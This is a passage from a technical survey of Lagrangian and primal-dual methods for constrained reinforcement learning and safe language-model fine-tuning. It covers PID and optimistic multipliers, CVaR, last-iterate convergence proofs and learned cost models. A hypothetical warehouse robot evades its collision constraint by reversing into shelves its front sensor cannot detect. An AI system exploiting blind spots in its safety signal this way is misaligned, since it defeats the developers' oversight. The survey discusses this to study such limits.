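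Raising K_I on its own also removed the oscillations in Stooke and colleagues' experiments, but the robots earned less reward. At K_I = 0.1, the multiplier swung between extremes from one round to the next, which left little opportunity to learn the task. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, most of the oscillation disappeared and rewards stayed high. In four tasks, adding the proportional term reduced total violations during training for every K_I below about 0.1. Stooke and colleagues demonstrated the derivative term in the Doggo task, where it removed the remaining overshoot.

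The gains still need tuning, and *CSPO* (2026) lists the additional settings as a drawback of PID control. Suitable gains also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the right multiplier ten times larger, so gains that worked before respond too weakly. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient, and training then hardly changed across a hundredfold range of reward scales.

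### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, add two features to the PID rule. The auditor's limit starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly to the real limit. The auditor also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences other than the multiplier, and compensates for them. The table shows how often the learner broke the limit during training, followed by its average cost. PPO, TRPO and TD3 are standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

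| Algorithm and task | Plain multiplier | PID | Zhang and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, CarPush | 68% / 43 | 62% / 34 | 42% / 29 |
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% / 54 | 72% / 49 | 47% / 30 |
| TRPO, CarPush | 55% / 31 | 45% / 26 | 29% / 20 |
| TRPO, RacecarGoal | 64% / 44 | 49% / 31 | 34% / 22 |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% / 43 | 70% / 39 | 41% / 21 |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% / 43 | 73% / 42 | 71% / 40 |

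The new rule had the lowest violation rate in every row, but its rate never fell below 29%. In a swimming task, policies trained with PID still broke the limit 28% to 38% of the time after training, and those trained with the new rule broke it 12% to 14% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe their method as robust to its settings because every setting they tried beat PID. But changing one gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate in RacecarGoal with PPO from 20% to 70%, close to PID's 79% in the same test.

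A larger study found that neither of the two older rules was consistently better. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, carried out 2,480 training runs on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to map the trade-off between reward and cost, then compared the best fixed multiplier for each limit with the plain and PID rules. The table gives average reward and cost over the last 5% of training in the four navigation tasks, with ten runs per entry.

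| Task | Limit 10: fixed | Limit 10: plain | Limit 10: PID | Limit 25: fixed | Limit 25: plain | Limit 25: PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| Goal | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |
| Button | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 |
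| Push | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 |

The plain rule met the limit of 10 in all four tasks, while PID met it only in Circle. At a limit of 25, the ranking reversed. PID met the limit in every task except Goal, while the plain rule met it only in Circle, although it missed by less than 2 in the other tasks. A benchmark that tested a single limit could therefore have favoured either rule. Spoor and colleagues used the same PID gains throughout, with the derivative term switched off, so better tuning might have helped PID. In Goal, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 also reduced the plain rule's reward by about 70%.

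An auditor that plays its exact best response switches the multiplier abruptly between zero and the highest permitted value whenever the cost crosses the limit. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a gradual best response instead, which takes a short numerical search to compute. This method met the limit on mean cost in all six settings tested.

### Average cost and the worst episodes

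A limit on mean cost can hide rare disasters. If 95 of every 100 episodes have zero cost and the other five have a cost of 500 each, the mean is 25, and a multiplier with a limit of 25 will not rise. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) saw something similar in *Sauté RL* when they trained policies to balance a double pendulum. Lagrangian training met the limit on average, but the policies favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others.

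One stricter option is to limit conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead of the mean cost. CVaR is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 1%. The loop stays the same, except that the multiplier's update uses CVaR.

Sootla and colleagues drop the multiplier. They treat the limit as a budget, subtract each cost from it during the episode, and give the policy the remaining budget as an input. Once the budget runs out, every further step carries a large penalty. They prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within budget with probability one. In practice the penalty must be finite, and very large values brought back some over-budget episodes, probably for numerical reasons.

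The table shows costs during training with TRPO: the mean, then the level that 90% of episodes stay within, then the level for 99%.

| Method | Reacher (budget 10) | Point Goal (budget 20) |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 / 19.1 / 19.4 | 16.2 / 52.0 / 55.1 |
| Plain multiplier | 6.4 / 12.4 / 14.9 | 19.2 / 52.0 / 55.1 |
| PID multiplier | 5.7 / 10.0 / 10.9 | 18.2 / 52.0 / 59.8 |
| Multiplier on CVaR | 7.8 / 13.9 / 17.4 | 0.9 / 0.0 / 33.0 |
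| Visible budget | 4.5 / 8.8 / 9.1 | 0.2 / 0.0 / 0.0 |

In Point Goal, the unconstrained policy had a mean cost below 20, so the plain and PID multipliers had nothing to correct, even though at least a tenth of episodes had a cost of 52 or more. PID control makes the mean track the limit more closely, but it doesn't address these high-cost episodes. In Reacher, where the constraint did matter, none of the multiplier methods converged. CVaR removed most of the high-cost episodes in Point Goal but did worse than the plain multiplier in Reacher.

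The visible budget gave the best results in both tasks, and in Point Goal it reduced the task score by only about 6% compared with the plain multiplier. It didn't quite make safety certain, since a mean cost of 0.2 with no cost in 99% of episodes implies that the remaining episodes averaged about 20, roughly the whole budget. The method also doesn't prevent violations while the policy is still learning. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also tracks past costs in the state but keeps the penalty bounded, which allows it to prove bounds on regret and total violation instead of aiming for safety in every episode.

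### A multiplier for each state

Even a limit on every episode lets the learner choose where to use up the violations it is allowed. An alternative is to require the policy to stay safe from each state onwards, with a separate multiplier λ(s) for each state s. Because there are too many states to list, a neural network produces the multipliers. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), λ(s) keeps rising for states that no policy in training has made safe, so the learner comes to avoid them.

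The survey describes a proof that such training converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof requires the networks that estimate reward and cost to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multipliers slowest. For each of these, the step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. Steps proportional to 1/k in round k meet this condition, but a constant step, such as the 0.035 in the worked example, does not.

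A multiplier network is also harder to train than a single multiplier, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a method for stabilizing the training. A single multiplier may sometimes be enough. In theory, the method in *EigenSafe* (2025) needs a multiplier that depends on state and action, but in the paper's experiments a single number grew large enough to enforce the constraints.

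### Harms that the cost signal omits

All these auditors depend on a cost signal that the developers define in advance. A multiplier doesn't search for other harms, so it can't respond to one that the signal omits, whereas the subgroup auditor in fair classification could find a mistreated group that nobody had named.

Suppose a warehouse robot detects collisions only through a sensor on its front bumper. A policy can then evade the constraint by reversing into shelves. Its measured cost is zero, so the multiplier falls and training favours reversing whenever it saves time. CVaR, a visible budget and per-state multipliers would not detect these collisions either, because they use the same sensor readings.

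A sensor that misses 40% of collisions at random is easier to correct for. A limit of 25 recorded collisions then allows about 42 real ones, but developers who know the miss rate can restore the intended limit by lowering the recorded limit to 15. This correction doesn't work for the blind spot behind the robot, because the share of collisions that go unrecorded rises as the policy learns to reverse.

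## From guarantees on average to guarantees for the final model

Most convergence theorems for these games cover a mixture of all the models produced during training, but developers rarely deploy such mixtures. Mixtures take a lot of storage, and Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, warn that any single policy drawn from a mixture may badly violate the constraint. Developers therefore deploy the last policy, which those theorems don't cover.

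### A settled average and an unsettled model

In the two-model game from the first section, Model A has error 0.10 and violation 0.30, and Model B has error 0.30 and violation 0. The limit on violation is 0.15. The table shows that section's run, in which the learner plays its best response and the auditor adds each round's excess to λ.

| Round | λ | Model | Its violation | Average violation so far |
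|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.60 | A | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.75 | B | 0 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.60 | A | 0.30 | 0.257 |
| 8 | 0.75 | B | 0 | 0.225 |
| 20 | 0.75 | B | 0 | 0.180 |
| 105 | 0.60 | A | 0.30 | 0.157 |

The average violation approaches 0.15, but no single model has that violation. From round 6 onwards, a developer who stops after an odd round gets a model at twice the limit, and one who stops after an even round gets the model with three times the error. Smaller auditor steps wouldn't stop this switching. If the auditor multiplied each excess by 0.01, λ would eventually stay within 0.0015 of its equilibrium value of 2/3, but the learner would still alternate between A and B.

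Neural networks show similar behaviour. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, trained a classifier under several fairness constraints and tracked each one after accuracy had settled. The current model violated each constraint but one in 30% to 45% of iterations, and at least one constraint in 85% of iterations.

### Why gradient steps circle

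The switching might seem to come from having only two models to choose from. A reinforcement learner can do better, because one policy can randomise its actions. Suppose, then, that a single system uses A with probability p, and that training adjusts p gradually. The Lagrangian becomes

L = 0.20 + 0.30 · (p − 1/2) · (λ − 2/3).

The equilibrium, p = 1/2 and λ = 2/3, is now a single system, but gradient steps still don't reach it. When p is above 1/2, the violation exceeds the limit and λ rises. Once λ passes 2/3, p starts to fall, but λ keeps rising until p is back at 1/2. λ is then at its highest, so p keeps falling, and it is furthest below 1/2 when λ returns to 2/3.

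If both players move at the same time with step size η, the squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by exactly 1 + 0.09η² in every round, so the path spirals outwards. With η = 1, a full circuit takes about 22 rounds and the distance doubles every 16 rounds, until p reaches 0 or 1. If the players take turns, and the auditor sees the learner's new p before it moves, the path stays on a closed curve around the equilibrium and doesn't converge to it. Averaging over a circuit cancels most of the error, which is why the mixture can be good even when every point on the path is bad.

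### Damping the cycle

One remedy, regularisation, adds a small pull to each player. The learner gets a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its policy is, and the auditor shrinks its multiplier slightly in every round:

λ ← (1 − ημ) · λ + η · excess,

with λ set to zero if the result is negative. The pulls turn the circle into an inward spiral but also move its centre. The multiplier comes to rest only when the excess equals μλ, so the final system breaks the limit by that amount.

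In the two-model game, suppose both pulls have strength 0.1, with a quadratic pull towards p = 1/2 standing in for entropy. At the best step size, the distance to the resting point halves about every 13 rounds, but the system settles at p = 0.7, with a violation of 0.21. Reducing the strength of both pulls to 0.01 lowers the violation to 0.157, which cuts the excess to a ninth, but halving the distance then takes about 1,250 rounds, making training about 95 times slower.

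The augmented Lagrangian, which dates from 1969, avoids this bias. For a constraint that is violated or nearly so, the learner minimises

error + λ · excess + (c/2) · excess².

Its gradient is the same as if the multiplier were λ + c · excess, so the penalty responds immediately to a violation. The extra term disappears when the excess is zero, so the equilibrium does not change. With c = 2 and a step size of 1, the distance in the two-model game halves about every 15 rounds, and the violation settles at exactly 0.15.

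The quadratic term can also make a good single model reachable when no multiplier alone can. The first section described a model with one parameter x, error cos x and violation sin x. If the limit is 0.6, the best permissible model has x = arcsin(0.6), and the matching multiplier is 0.75. But at that multiplier, this model has the highest penalised loss, so gradient descent moves away from it. Adding the quadratic term with c above about 1.95 turns the same point into a local minimum.

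### Optimistic multiplier steps

Deep-learning researchers more often use optimistic steps, in which the auditor also reacts to the latest change in the excess:

λ ← λ + η · excess + ω · (excess − previous excess).

If the violation is shrinking, the last term is negative and slows the multiplier before it overshoots. Over many rounds, the updates add up to a multiplier equal to η times the running total of excess plus ω times the current excess. This is the PID rule from the previous section without its derivative term.

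Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, point out that PI control's multiplier is also the one a learner effectively faces under the augmented Lagrangian, with c equal to ω. The two methods produce the same sequence of models when constraints require exact equality, and converge to the same set of solutions when constraints set upper limits. PI control had worked well in experiments but lacked a convergence proof, which this equivalence supplies. If the model starts close enough to a strict local solution that meets standard regularity conditions, its distance from that solution shrinks by a constant factor per step.

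The proof applies to the last iterate and allows non-convex models, but it is local, so it doesn't establish that training will get close enough to a solution or that the solution will be good. A large ω damps oscillations more strongly but makes the learner's problem ill-conditioned, meaning the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others. The equivalence requires the learner to take only one gradient step per multiplier update. If the learner takes several, the augmented Lagrangian recalculates the excess at each step, while the optimistic rule keeps the multiplier fixed. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend the explicit augmented Lagrangian in that case.

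### Solving the learner's problem first

A two-level method lets the learner finish, or nearly finish, adapting to the current λ before the auditor moves. The table above shows that an exact best response isn't enough, because it jumps from A to B as λ crosses 2/3. An entropy bonus of strength τ replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.20 − 0.30λ)/τ)).

With τ = 0.05 and the auditor's original rule, the violation is 0.295 in round 1, 0.218 in round 5, 0.174 in round 7 and 0.154 in round 10. By round 20 it is 0.150, and the system from that round meets the constraint almost exactly without any averaging.

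A smaller τ interferes less with the learner's task but makes the curve steeper. With τ = 0.01, the auditor's step of 1 is too large near the equilibrium, and λ overshoots by more each time. The auditor must therefore take smaller steps as τ shrinks, so a more accurate solution requires more rounds.

### How fast the last policy converges

Researchers have used these remedies to prove global guarantees for a single final policy in constrained Markov decision processes. A policy is ε-optimal if its reward is at most ε below the best reward the constraints allow and it violates each constraint by at most ε. The theorems bound how many policy-gradient evaluations a method needs to find such a policy.

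In 2023, Dongsheng Ding and colleagues proved a bound proportional to 1/ε⁶ for a regularised method with a single constraint. They assumed coverage, meaning that every state has some chance of being the starting state, so a warehouse robot, for example, would have to begin some episodes in the middle of a collision. Adrian Müller and colleagues removed that assumption in 2024, but their bound grows as 1/ε¹⁰ and applies only to episodes of fixed length. Lu and colleagues' augmented Lagrangian method takes about 1/ε² multiplier updates, and solving the learner's problem before each update brings the total to about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. Like Ding and colleagues' method, it requires coverage.

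In October 2026, Lu and colleagues obtained faster rates without coverage in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, where they regularise both players. The table compares the bounds for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for every action in every state. The third column shows how many times larger each bound is at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Method | Bound grows as | Relative cost at ε = 0.1 | Conditions |
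|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10,000,000,000 | Fixed-length episodes |
| Ding and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 | One constraint, coverage |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 1/ε⁶ | 1,000,000 | Two-level, coverage |
| October 2026, one policy step per round | 1/ε⁵ | 100,000 | None of the above |
| The same, from a good starting policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 3,200 | None of the above |
| October 2026, two-level | 1/ε² | 100 | Two-level |

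The third column shows how quickly each bound grows as the required accuracy increases. It doesn't give the number of training steps, because each bound also has its own constant. Halving ε multiplies the two-level bound by 4, the 1/ε³·⁵ bound by about 11 and the 1/ε¹⁰ bound by 1,024. A two-level method from 2022 had already reached 1/ε², but it needed coverage and a more complicated multiplier update.

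The methods with one policy step per round work because the auditor moves slowly. If λ barely changes between rounds, so does the best policy, and a single update is enough to stay close to it. The 1/ε⁵ bound requires the auditor's step size to be proportional to ε⁴. Solving the first round's problem accurately keeps the learner close to its target from the start, which allows steps proportional to ε²·⁵. With K policy steps per round, the bound is (1/ε)^(2 + 3/2ᴷ). Three steps give an exponent of 2.375, so most of the benefit of a full inner solution comes from the first few steps.

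After the multiplier has finished training, the method runs a short extra round of policy optimisation against the final λ and returns the resulting policy. A developer who applies the theorem must do the same, rather than save the policy from the last training round.

### Where these proofs stop

All of Lu and colleagues' October results assume Slater's condition, which requires that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare. The constants can also be very large. In their basic two-level theorem, the auditor's step size is τ(1 − γ)³/m for m constraints. With one constraint, τ = 0.1 and the common discount factor γ = 0.99, the step size is 0.0000001, compared with 0.035 in the previous section's code example.

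For problems with too many states to list, they extend the 1/ε³·⁵ bound to log-linear policies, which score each action by a weighted sum of fixed features and turn the scores into probabilities. The features must predict the long-run value of every action with an error of at most order ε⁴, or roughly 0.0001 at ε = 0.1. The augmented Lagrangian paper required an error of order ε¹⁶. A neural network learns its features during training, so neither theorem covers it. The October experiments were on small tabular problems, where the regularised method converged and an unregularised one kept oscillating. Lu and colleagues tested the augmented Lagrangian with neural networks on Safety-Gymnasium, where it performed about as well as the established methods, though without a guarantee.

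The figures above also assume that each policy's value is known. A learner in an unknown environment has to estimate these values by exploring, which takes many episodes. Tran and colleagues reduce the number of episodes in the tabular case from about 1/ε¹⁴ to about 1/ε⁶. Ignoring constants, that is a hundred million times fewer at ε = 0.1. They also prove guarantees for large state spaces with suitable structure, but only for log-linear policies and episodes of fixed length.

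### When a rich network doesn't need a mixture

For supervised learning, the usual guarantee again applies to a model drawn at random from those produced during training. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves such a guarantee for a method that solves the learner's problem in each round. The guarantee does not apply when the learner and multiplier alternate gradient steps, although that worked well in the paper's experiments with one multiplier update per pass through the data.

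Elenter and colleagues explain why a single network can nevertheless come close to meeting the constraints. Their argument compares the network with an ideal learner that may choose any function from a convex set. If the loss is strongly convex in the function's outputs, the ideal learner has only one best response to each multiplier. There are no ties like the one between A and B, so it has no reason to switch. A network that can approximate every function in the set to within ν should behave similarly. At the best multiplier, they prove that

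(difference in constraint values)² ≤ 2βMν · (1 + Σλ) · (1 + √(β/κ))².

The left side compares the network with the ideal solution, which meets every constraint. M limits how fast the losses can change, and β and κ are upper and lower bounds on the curvature of the multiplier's optimisation problem. Wider networks can have a smaller ν, but the violation shrinks only with the square root of ν. If M, β, κ and the sum of the multipliers are all 1, the right side is 16ν, and ν must be about 0.00016 to keep the difference below 0.05.

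The result also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest penalised loss, so it relies on an oracle just as the mixture theorems do. And the constraints must be convex in the network's outputs, which allows average cross-entropy but rules out a count of approvals.

### When the auditor is a network too

In adversarial training and attribute removal, the auditor's problem is non-convex. In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) studied how hard it is to find even a local equilibrium in such games. They call a pair of choices an (ε, δ)-local equilibrium if neither player can gain ε or more by moving a distance of at most δ.

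The difficulty depends on δ. Suppose the payoff and its gradient each change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and ε = 0.01. For δ below 0.01, every point qualifies. For δ up to about 0.14, an equilibrium always exists, but finding one can be hard. When δ is comparable to the size of the whole permitted region, there may be no equilibrium. For example, suppose the learner chooses x to minimise (x − y)² and the auditor chooses y to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The learner can gain by matching y whenever the numbers differ, and the auditor can gain by moving away whenever they are equal. Deciding whether a game has an equilibrium when δ is this large is NP-hard.

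In the middle range, the problem is PPAD-complete. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, for the same reason that a path with one end must have another. Following the path can take exponentially long, and no known algorithm avoids this in general. The class also includes finding a Nash equilibrium in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that an algorithm that can only query the payoff and its gradient may need a number of queries exponential in the number of variables, even when the payoff is smooth and the required accuracy is moderate.

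Minimising a smooth non-convex loss is far easier. Every sufficiently large step of gradient descent lowers the loss by some minimum amount, and a bounded loss can't keep falling forever, so the number of queries grows only in proportion to 1/ε. A game has no comparable measure of progress, because the auditor's step can undo the learner's gains and the two can end up back where they started.

### Which auditors the hardness results cover

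The 2020 proof relies on coupled constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. In most training games, the auditor can pick any multiplier up to the ceiling, or any small change to an image, whatever the network's parameters are. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) observes that the 2020 lower bounds apply even to games that have efficient algorithms once the coupling is removed. The coupling therefore caused the hardness, at least in those cases.

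Four papers from 2026 removed this restriction. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026) proved that the problem is PPAD-hard when each player independently picks numbers between 0 and 1. The earlier proofs used the coupling to keep the players' choices close together. Payoffs can't easily do this in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by imitating the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead embedded a second hard problem in the game, so that any equilibrium gives a solution to either the first problem or the second.

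*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) then proved the exponential query bound. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) proved PPAD-hardness even for payoffs built only from products of two variables and simpler terms, with each variable in at most three terms.

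In *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) found a weaker form of hardness when each player controls a single number. To reach accuracy ε, any deterministic algorithm needs a number of queries that grows at least as fast as 1/√ε. Every two extra decimal places of precision multiply this bound by ten, but it isn't prohibitive at ordinary accuracy. The exponential bounds require many variables, which neural networks have.

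In the multiplier-only games of safe reinforcement learning, the Lagrangian is linear in λ. When the auditor's side is linear or concave and the players' constraints are independent, known algorithms find a local solution in polynomial time, so the results above don't make these games intractable. At such a solution, the auditor can't gain more than ε by changing λ, so the single model exceeds the constraint's limit by at most ε/(ceiling − λ). With a ceiling of 10, λ = 2 and ε = 0.08, that is 0.01. If λ has reached its ceiling, this bound no longer holds, and the learner may be stuck at a local optimum that violates the constraint. At the end of training, a developer can check whether λ has reached its ceiling.

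The hardness results for games between two networks concern the worst case, and some special cases are tractable. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves that alternating gradient steps converge to a global equilibrium with high probability when both players are very wide two-layer networks with random starting weights. The distance from equilibrium shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The proof requires the game's objective to be strongly convex in the learner network's outputs and strongly concave in the auditor network's outputs. Even in these games, training may diverge if the players move simultaneously.

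The required width grows with the cube of the number of training examples, divided by the number of inputs. For 1,000 examples with 100 inputs each, that is about ten million hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also excludes the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, but it covers smooth approximations.

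## Learned cost models as auditors of language models

Developers can adjust a robot's multiplier using readings from a collision sensor, but no sensor detects harmful text. To limit harm in a language model's answers, they train a second network, the cost model, to predict how harmful people would rate each answer, and they adjust the multiplier using its scores. The cost model determines what counts as a violation, so the auditor's reliability depends on the accuracy of those predictions.

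### Separate ratings for help and harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to fine-tune language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Each preference combines judgments about helpfulness and harm, so people may favor a thorough answer to a criminal's question because it is helpful or reject it because it is harmful.

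In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence or privacy violation. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

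The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the safety labels. If answer a is more harmful than answer b, its loss on the pair is

−ln σ(C(a) − C(b)) − ln σ(s_a · C(a)) − ln σ(s_b · C(b)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and s is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one. The ranking term pushes a's score above b's, while the label terms push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below zero.

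Ideally, every answer would have a cost below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limit the average:

maximise E[reward] subject to E[cost] ≤ −d.

A larger d makes the limit stricter. As with the robots, a limit on average cost can hide a few very harmful answers. The auditor tracks a moving average of recent costs and updates λ by

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d),

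where α is a step size. This keeps λ positive and makes large multipliers change faster. The learner also pays a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, the version from which the round started.

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds, starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round they collected ratings of the current model's answers and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, they also added prompts that had drawn harmful answers from the latest version.

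| Round | Limit on average cost | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | Main change in the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.6% | Costs fell |
| 2 | −3 | 84.5% | Harmful answers became rarer |
| 3 | −3 | 85.9% | Rewards rose, and most answers stayed harmless |

Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 compared the answers.

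The human labels are good evidence that the learner came to satisfy the constraint, because they don't depend on the cost model's scores. The new cost model in each round probably helped, since it had been trained on the learner's recent answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability, but a learned cost model still measures the harm.

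### A search over one number

The drift penalty also simplifies the mathematics. It is usually a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(π/π_ref) over the new model's answers, where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new model and the reference model give to an answer. With reward r, cost c and limit τ, the learner facing a fixed λ maximises

E[r − λ(c − τ)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

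For each prompt x, let Z(x) be the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the reference model's answers, and define a policy

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r − λc)/β) / Z(x).

Substituting this definition shows that, for any policy π,

E[r − λc] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ).

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are identical, so π_λ is the learner's unique best response. The auditor then only has to find the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

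g(λ) = β · E[ln Z(x)] + λτ.

The slope of g is τ minus the average cost under π_λ, and its curvature is the average variance of the cost divided by β. Because the curvature is never negative, average cost never rises as λ grows, so a binary search finds the right multiplier. The drift penalty smooths the learner's response to λ, as the entropy bonus did in the two-model game.

Suppose the reference model answers a risky question in full half the time and declines otherwise. A full answer has reward 2 and cost 1, a refusal has reward 0 and cost −1, β is 1, and the limit is −0.5. The best response gives full answers with probability 1/(1 + exp(2λ − 2)). A search between 0 and 4 goes as follows:

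| λ | Share of full answers | Average cost | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | −0.76 | Lower λ |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | Raise λ |
| 1.5 | 27% | −0.46 | Raise λ |
| 1.75 | 18% | −0.64 | Lower λ |

The search converges to λ = 1.55, where π_λ gives full answers 25% of the time. The search requires no fine-tuning, because developers can estimate the average cost for every λ by reweighting one set of answers from the reference model. Producing answers from π_λ is harder, because nobody can list every possible answer to compute Z(x) exactly. Developers can either train a network to approximate π_λ or choose among sampled answers.

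### Optimistic updates during fine-tuning

Developers deploy the last iterate of a fine-tuned network, but the iterates can keep cycling under plain multiplier updates. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) have both players make a provisional move in each round and use those moves to correct their actual ones. They prove that the last policy and multiplier approach the equilibrium at a geometric rate if the learner can choose any distribution over answers.

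The proof assumes that some policy meets every constraint by some margin, that scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability. For a neural network, Li and colleagues prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best policy the network can represent. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability, which is tiny for long texts. If each token in a 100-token answer has a probability of 10%, the whole answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

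In a small test, one of two answers has reward 1 and the other 0, and the constraint allows the first at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gives the first answer 30% of the time, so the best policy is to leave the model unchanged. A multiplier of 1 then exactly cancels the difference in reward. Plain updates kept oscillating, while optimistic updates converged.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They used an ordinary policy-training algorithm and made only the multiplier optimistic, so the experiment doesn't follow the method in the theorem exactly. They deliberately chose step sizes large enough to destabilise plain training. The optimistic version met the safety limit and ended with higher reward and lower cost than the plain version. However, the same models guided training and scored the final answers, so these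 results provide little evidence about harm that the cost model misses.

### Applying the multiplier to finished answers

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. The method estimates the multiplier λ from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. In use, the system generates 20 answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest r − λc. The table shows how λ depends on the limit for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

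| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost achieved |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Tightening the cost limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises the multiplier tenfold, because the model can barely produce answers with a lower cost. No multiplier brings the cost down to −5.00.

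Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated multiplier is close to the best one, but the bound is too loose to be useful here. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search stops at λ = 2, the theorem requires at least 6.7 billion answers per prompt. The experiments used 20, so the table is better evidence that the method works than the theorem is.

On 1,024 test prompts, the Safe RLHF project's learned reward and cost models rated this method best among those that leave the language model unchanged, although Safe RLHF itself did better. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers, raising the multiplier λ from 0 to 0.6 or 2.0 made almost no difference to helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge the two qualities. Its ratings of them had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models.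 That may be right, but the learned models come from the same line of work as the cost model under test and rely on a similar labelling scheme. Without human ratings, it is unclear how much the multiplier reduced actual harm.

### Errors in the cost model

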